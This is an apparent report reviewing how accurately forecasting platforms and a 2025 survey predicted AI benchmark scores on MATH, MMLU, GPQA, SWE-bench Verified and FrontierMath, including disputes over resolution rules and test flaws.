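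The Metaculus rules, like Hypermind's, did not mention code. The researcher who had helped collect the human scores pointed to a comment from early 2022, under a Metaculus question about MATH, that ruled out calculators. Forecasters on the newer questions might never have seen it. He argued that the people who took the test had worked without calculators, and that the American competitions behind many of the problems banned them. He did not object to calculators on MMLU, because many of the exams it draws on allow them.

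A reader replied that a calculator runs on the same hardware as the model, and that a language model could in principle contain the equivalent of a calculator. The researcher answered that an exam with a no-calculator rule still allows mental arithmetic. It makes sense to ban tools when comparing models with the students who took the test, and to allow them when forecasting what AI systems can do in practice. Forecasters who read the rules differently were predicting different things, and the difference of 27.5 points was much larger than any of the forecasting errors in June 2023.

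### Metaculus's wider record on AI

MATH and MMLU made up only a small part of Metaculus's AI questions. Mühlbacher and Scoblic, who both worked at Metaculus, reviewed 152 resolved AI questions in 2023 and found that the community had clearly beaten simple baselines. On numerical questions, the community's average error score was 0.096, compared with 0.172 for a forecast that treats every value in the allowed range as equally likely. That baseline is easy to beat, and the comparison doesn't show whether forecasters tended to guess too high or too low.

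Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, looked for that kind of bias. The tournament offered prizes and had 111 questions, of which 69 had clearly resolved. For each of those 69, he checked where the result fell in the closing forecast. If forecasts are unbiased, about as many results should land in the top tenth of the distribution as in any other tenth. Even closing forecasts could be long-range, since some questions had closed about two years before they resolved.

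Prieto found no overall bias across all 69 questions. Forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks, which fits the record on MATH and MMLU, but had overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of AI papers. He also saw no sign that the largest errors came from results published just before a deadline, as Minerva's had been.

Dillon had found weak signs of the opposite bias two years earlier. On 41 yes-or-no questions about whether some AI development would happen by a given date, the forecasts implied that 17 or 18 would happen, and 11 did. If the questions were independent, a total that low would have a 2.5% chance, but progress in AI affects many questions at once, so the true chance is higher. On 16 numerical questions, progress was faster than forecast on 8 and slower on 8. Only 2 of the 16 results fell in the middle half of the forecast distribution, where about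 8 should have been, so the forecasts were too narrow in both directions.

The yes-or-no questions also had much shorter horizons than those on MATH and MMLU, with a median of 77 days. Sometimes a development did not happen because nobody seemed to have tried, or because researchers had met the technical requirements but had not submitted the work to a journal, which the question also required.

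## Forecasts for GPQA, SWE-bench and FrontierMath, 2023 to 2025

By the end of 2024, MATH and MMLU were close to saturation, the point at which top scores are too near the maximum to distinguish between systems. Forecasts of the next record on such a test reveal little, because the record can rise by only a few points however fast AI improves. Developers began to report scores on harder tests, including GPQA, SWE-bench and FrontierMath, and forecasting questions then began to cover these tests too.

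### What the harder tests contain

GPQA dates from 2023 and has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Its creators wanted questions that people could not answer by searching the web. According to the background notes to a Manifold question, experts who had or were working towards a doctorate in the subject scored 65%, or 74% after discounting clear mistakes they recognised afterwards. Skilled people from other fields scored 34%, although they could use the web and spent an average of over half an hour on each question. GPT-4 initially scored 39%, and by March 2024 the best AI score was 59.5%. Developers usually report results on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions on which the experts agreed.

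SWE-bench tests programming with real problems reported on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. In one task, a function in a Python mathematics library should find every whole number *x* for which *x*<sup>*n*</sup> leaves the same remainder as *a* when divided by a prime *p*. If *a* is a multiple of *p*, 0 is a solution, but the function misses it. The AI system reads the report and changes the code. A program then runs tests that the system has not seen, to check that the change fixes the problem and breaks nothing else.

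The original SWE-bench has 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects. Some were unfair or impossible, so OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 tasks, with three engineers checking each one. In August 2024 it released 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. The best score on this version was 49% in October 2024 and 62.2% in December, according to Manifold's *Top SWE-Bench Verified score in 2025?*.

FrontierMath, which Epoch AI released in November 2024, has several hundred original mathematics problems that typically take experts hours or days to solve. Each has an answer that a program can check and is meant to have less than a 1% chance of being guessed correctly. About a quarter of the problems are at undergraduate level, half at graduate level and a quarter at research level. The best models initially solved 2% of them.

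### GPQA forecasts without a usable history

In March 2024, romeodean (2024) asked Metaculus forecasters, *What will be the best score on the GPQA benchmark before 2025?* The closing median was 87.6% and the result was 87.7%. But the question stayed open until 31 December, eleven days after OpenAI announced its o3 model with that score. Metaculus shows no earlier median, so there is no usable record of how well its forecasters anticipated progress on GPQA.

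Manifold traders disagreed about what would count as beating human experts in the market *Will a LLM beat human experts on GPQA by Jan 1, 2025?*, which defined expert performance as 74%. By one trader's account, the price was only about 50% five months before the deadline. In September 2024 OpenAI's o1 model scored about 78% on GPQA Diamond, but traders pointed out that the 74% came from a larger, 546-question version of the test, on which almost nobody reported scores. On Diamond, o1 beat the experts OpenAI recruited, who scored 69.7%, but not those in the GPQA paper, who scored 81.3%. The market's creator sold all his shares so that he could judge the question impartially, and eventually accepted the argument for using Diamond.

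### The AI Digest survey

A survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, provides a better record. From 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, 421 people forecast benchmark scores for the end of 2025, along with other signs of progress such as company revenues (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, *AI 2025 Forecasts*, 2025).

AI Digest found most of its respondents through the social network X and its own newsletter, and they were not typical of forecasters or AI researchers. Epoch AI reports that 73% had professional or academic experience in AI, and that four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

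The table compares the respondents' median forecasts with the results. On RE-Bench, a score of 0 matches the quality of the starting code and 1 matches that of an expert's solution, so scores are not percentages and can exceed 1.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Score shown to early respondents | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing reported software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
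| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench | Machine learning research | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld | Using a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |

The largest error was on Cybench, where the median forecast of 62% was 20 points too low. The median was too high on only one of the five benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified. Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later.

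Respondents could also give an 80% credible interval. On average across the five benchmarks, about 81% of these intervals contained the result, close to the 80% expected of calibrated forecasters. This is much better than the Hypermind crowd's record in 2022. However, only about 130 to 150 people gave a valid interval on each question, and they may have been more careful than the other respondents.

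### Why SWE-bench Verified scores fell short

Some respondents who expected high scores argued that programming tasks suited reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Others said that AI companies were specifically trying to raise their scores on this benchmark. A third argument was that scores tend to climb quickly through the middle of the range, so the record would soon rise from about 72% to near the ceiling.

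Epoch AI's reviewer thought these arguments were broadly right and was puzzled that scores had not come closer to 90%. Faulty tasks were one possible explanation, but earlier analyses had estimated that only 5% to 10% were faulty. In Epoch AI's own tests, 87% of the tasks had been solved by at least one model, so the highest achievable score was evidently above 80.9%.

OpenAI later found more faults than those analyses had. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers examined 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious problems in 59.4% of them. In the task about remainders, the tests also check fixes for two other faults that the description does not mention. Another task is to make a program read extra information in Python code, but the tests fail unless the new code contains a function called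 "get_annotation", a name the instructions do not mention.

The faulty tasks come to about 82, or 16% of the benchmark. A system that solved every other task and none of these would score 83.6%, which is below the median forecast of 88%. But higher scores were possible, because GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. OpenAI found that models had seen some of the problems and solutions in training, which raised their scores. In one case, GPT-5.2 recalled a detail that the hidden tests required. The faulty tests lowered scores and probably explain part of the shortfall, but nobody has measured how much.

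The 72% that some respondents started from was o3's reported score of 71.7%. Binksmith and colleagues did not count this score, which they described as pass@5, meaning that a task counted as solved if any of five attempts passed. The survey accepted only pass@1 scores, which allow one attempt per task. A model with a 20% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt has a 67% chance of solving it at least once in five. Binksmith and colleagues excluded pass@5 scores because programmers fixing real software cannot normally check several answers against the hidden tests and submit the one that passes.

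Under the survey's rules, the record was about 62% at the end of 2024 and 70% in May 2025. It rose by about 19 points over the year, more than the 16 points between o3's score of 71.7% and the median forecast. Respondents who started from o3's score may therefore have judged the pace of progress well but started from too high a score. This can't explain every high forecast, since some respondents started from 55%.

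### SWE-bench forecasts on Metaculus and Manifold

Metaculus's *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified by December 31st* and a matching Manifold market followed the survey's question. Metaculus also ran a version with students at Harvard. The forecasts changed a lot in a few months.

| Date | Platform | Forecast for the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Metaculus, 5 forecasters | Median of 79.8% |
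| 12 February 2025 | Manifold | 58% chance of a score of 85% or more |
| 17 February 2025 | Metaculus, 10 forecasters | Median of 94.2% |
| Late October 2025 | Manifold | 59% chance of a score from 75% to 85% |

The December forecast was 1.1 points too low, while the February median was 13.3 points too high. With so few forecasters, one or two people can move the median a long way, and different people may have made the forecasts in each month. But the Manifold traders were also too optimistic in February, giving only a 24% chance to the range from 75% to 85%, which contained the result.

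Other forecasts from the same period also overestimated progress. In February 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus's *When will models hit 90% on SWE-Bench (Verified Version)* (2024) was September 2025, but the record was 80.9% at the end of the year. *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress published by the research group AI Futures Project, predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025. The actual figure was 74.5%, and AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* called progress on the benchmark "surprisingly slow".

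An earlier Metaculus question, *What will be the best score on the SWE-Bench (unassisted) benchmark* (2024), covered the original SWE-bench. Its closing median was 30.9%, and the result was 29.4%. Like the GPQA question, it stayed open until the last day of 2024, so the small error is weak evidence of accuracy in long-range forecasting.

### How o3 changed the FrontierMath forecasts

The survey had been open for three weeks when OpenAI announced on 20 December 2024 that o3 had scored about 24% on FrontierMath, up from a previous best of 2%. o3's score was already higher than the median forecast that earlier respondents had given for the end of 2025.

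Epoch AI puts the median forecast from before the announcement roughly 30 points below the eventual result of 40.7%, which makes it about 11%. The median from after the announcement was about 10 points too high, or roughly 51%. The survey's overall median of 40% was almost exactly right only because it combined forecasts that were far too low with others that were too high. If AI Digest had closed the survey before the announcement, the FrontierMath forecast would have been another large underestimate.

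Manifold traders had to switch to a new market after o3 because four of the five ranges in the first one covered scores below 30% and no longer divided up the likely results well. The replacement had narrower ranges at higher scores. On 12 February 2025, traders in a small cash-prize version of it gave a 59% chance to a score above 50%. Metaculus's median that month was 65.7%.

In Epoch AI's independent tests, o3 scored at most 18.7%, about five points below the figure forecasters had seen. This difference could explain much of the error in the forecasts that survey respondents made after the announcement. Reducing their median of about 51% in proportion to the lower starting score gives about 40%, and subtracting the five points gives about 46%. The difference explains less of the error on Metaculus, where the same adjustments give forecasts of 51% or 60%, well above the result.

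The speed of the jump probably misled forecasters too. Epoch AI's reviewer had expected a score clearly above 50% and thought even 75% was reasonable. He later thought he had put too much weight on the rise from 2% to about 25% within about a month of the benchmark's release. He had also reasoned that models able to solve most graduate-level problems would score close to 75%. But the difficulty levels did not match how hard the problems were for models, partly because an informal argument is sometimes enough to guess an answer.

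By October 2025 the forecasts had moved in the opposite direction. On the 17th, Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) reported that the best single-run score Epoch had seen was 29%. Models had together solved 57% of the problems at least once, but no single model could reliably solve that many. Late that month, Manifold traders gave a 57% chance that the final score would be below 35%, and only a 9% chance that it would be between 40% and 45%, which is where it ended up. In February traders had given that range 12%, so eight more months of evidence had not made the market more accurate.

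OpenAI then released GPT-5.2 in December, with a reported score of 40.3%. The last Metaculus estimate was 42.4%, but it is undated and may have come after that announcement.

### Cost limits and who reports the score

The survey also required that running a system cost no more than paying a person to do the same work to the same standard. Binksmith and colleagues listed o3's 24% as unconfirmed because they could only estimate what the run had cost. Manifold's market *Top FrontierMath score in 2025?* allowed systems to run for a week or more and took 25.2% as its starting score. An expensive system could therefore have set the record in the Manifold market while being ineligible in the survey.

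Traders on the main Manifold market disagreed about whether to trust scores from AI companies. OpenAI had reported 32% for a smaller model, o3-mini, which it had tested with its own software and allowed to run Python code. One trader objected that this was more than double Epoch AI's score for the model and that results from different test conditions were not comparable. Another was about 95% sure that the score was genuine and argued that people would actually use the model and software together. Manifold had already settled its first FrontierMath market based on the 32% score, before AI Digest had confirmed that the score would count.

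The final result came from Epoch AI's tests. OpenAI's own figure for GPT-5.2 was within half a point of the official 40.7%, so the choice of source made little difference by then. The choice had mattered much more for o3, when forecasters needed a starting score.

### Cotra's review of her own forecasts

Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who writes for Planned Obsolescence, answered the survey on 13 December 2024, a week before o3 was announced. She came third in the final ranking. In her review, she found that she had been somewhat too optimistic about almost every benchmark except FrontierMath, where o3 scored higher than she had forecast. She had also expected the leading AI companies' combined annualised revenue to reach about $17 billion, but it reached about $30.5 billion. She noted that people are usually thought to make the opposite errors, underestimating benchmark scores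 and overestimating how useful AI will be.

Her review shows that o3's results were not the only reason for high forecasts, because she made hers before seeing them. Some of AI Futures Project's staff made similar errors. *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that three staff members who shared their results came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. Relative to other respondents, one had their weakest result on SWE-bench Verified and the other two had theirs on RE-Bench, and all three had expected faster progress than occurred. This is a small group of people who follow AI closely, but they overestimated some scores despite doing well overall.

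Cotra's next forecasts erred in the other direction. In January 2026 she forecast the length of the programming tasks that AI systems could complete about half the time by the end of the year, measured by how long a human expert would need. Her median was 24 hours, up from just under five. By March she considered her software forecasts much too conservative, as she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026).

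OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026, but the record kept rising, reaching 87.6% in April, according to the benchmark tracker Codesota. The 2026 edition of the survey closed in January and covers results up to the end of December. One of its questions is about the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from dozens of benchmarks. The index rose from 155.1 in December 2025 to 162.5 in June 2026, according to Epoch AI.
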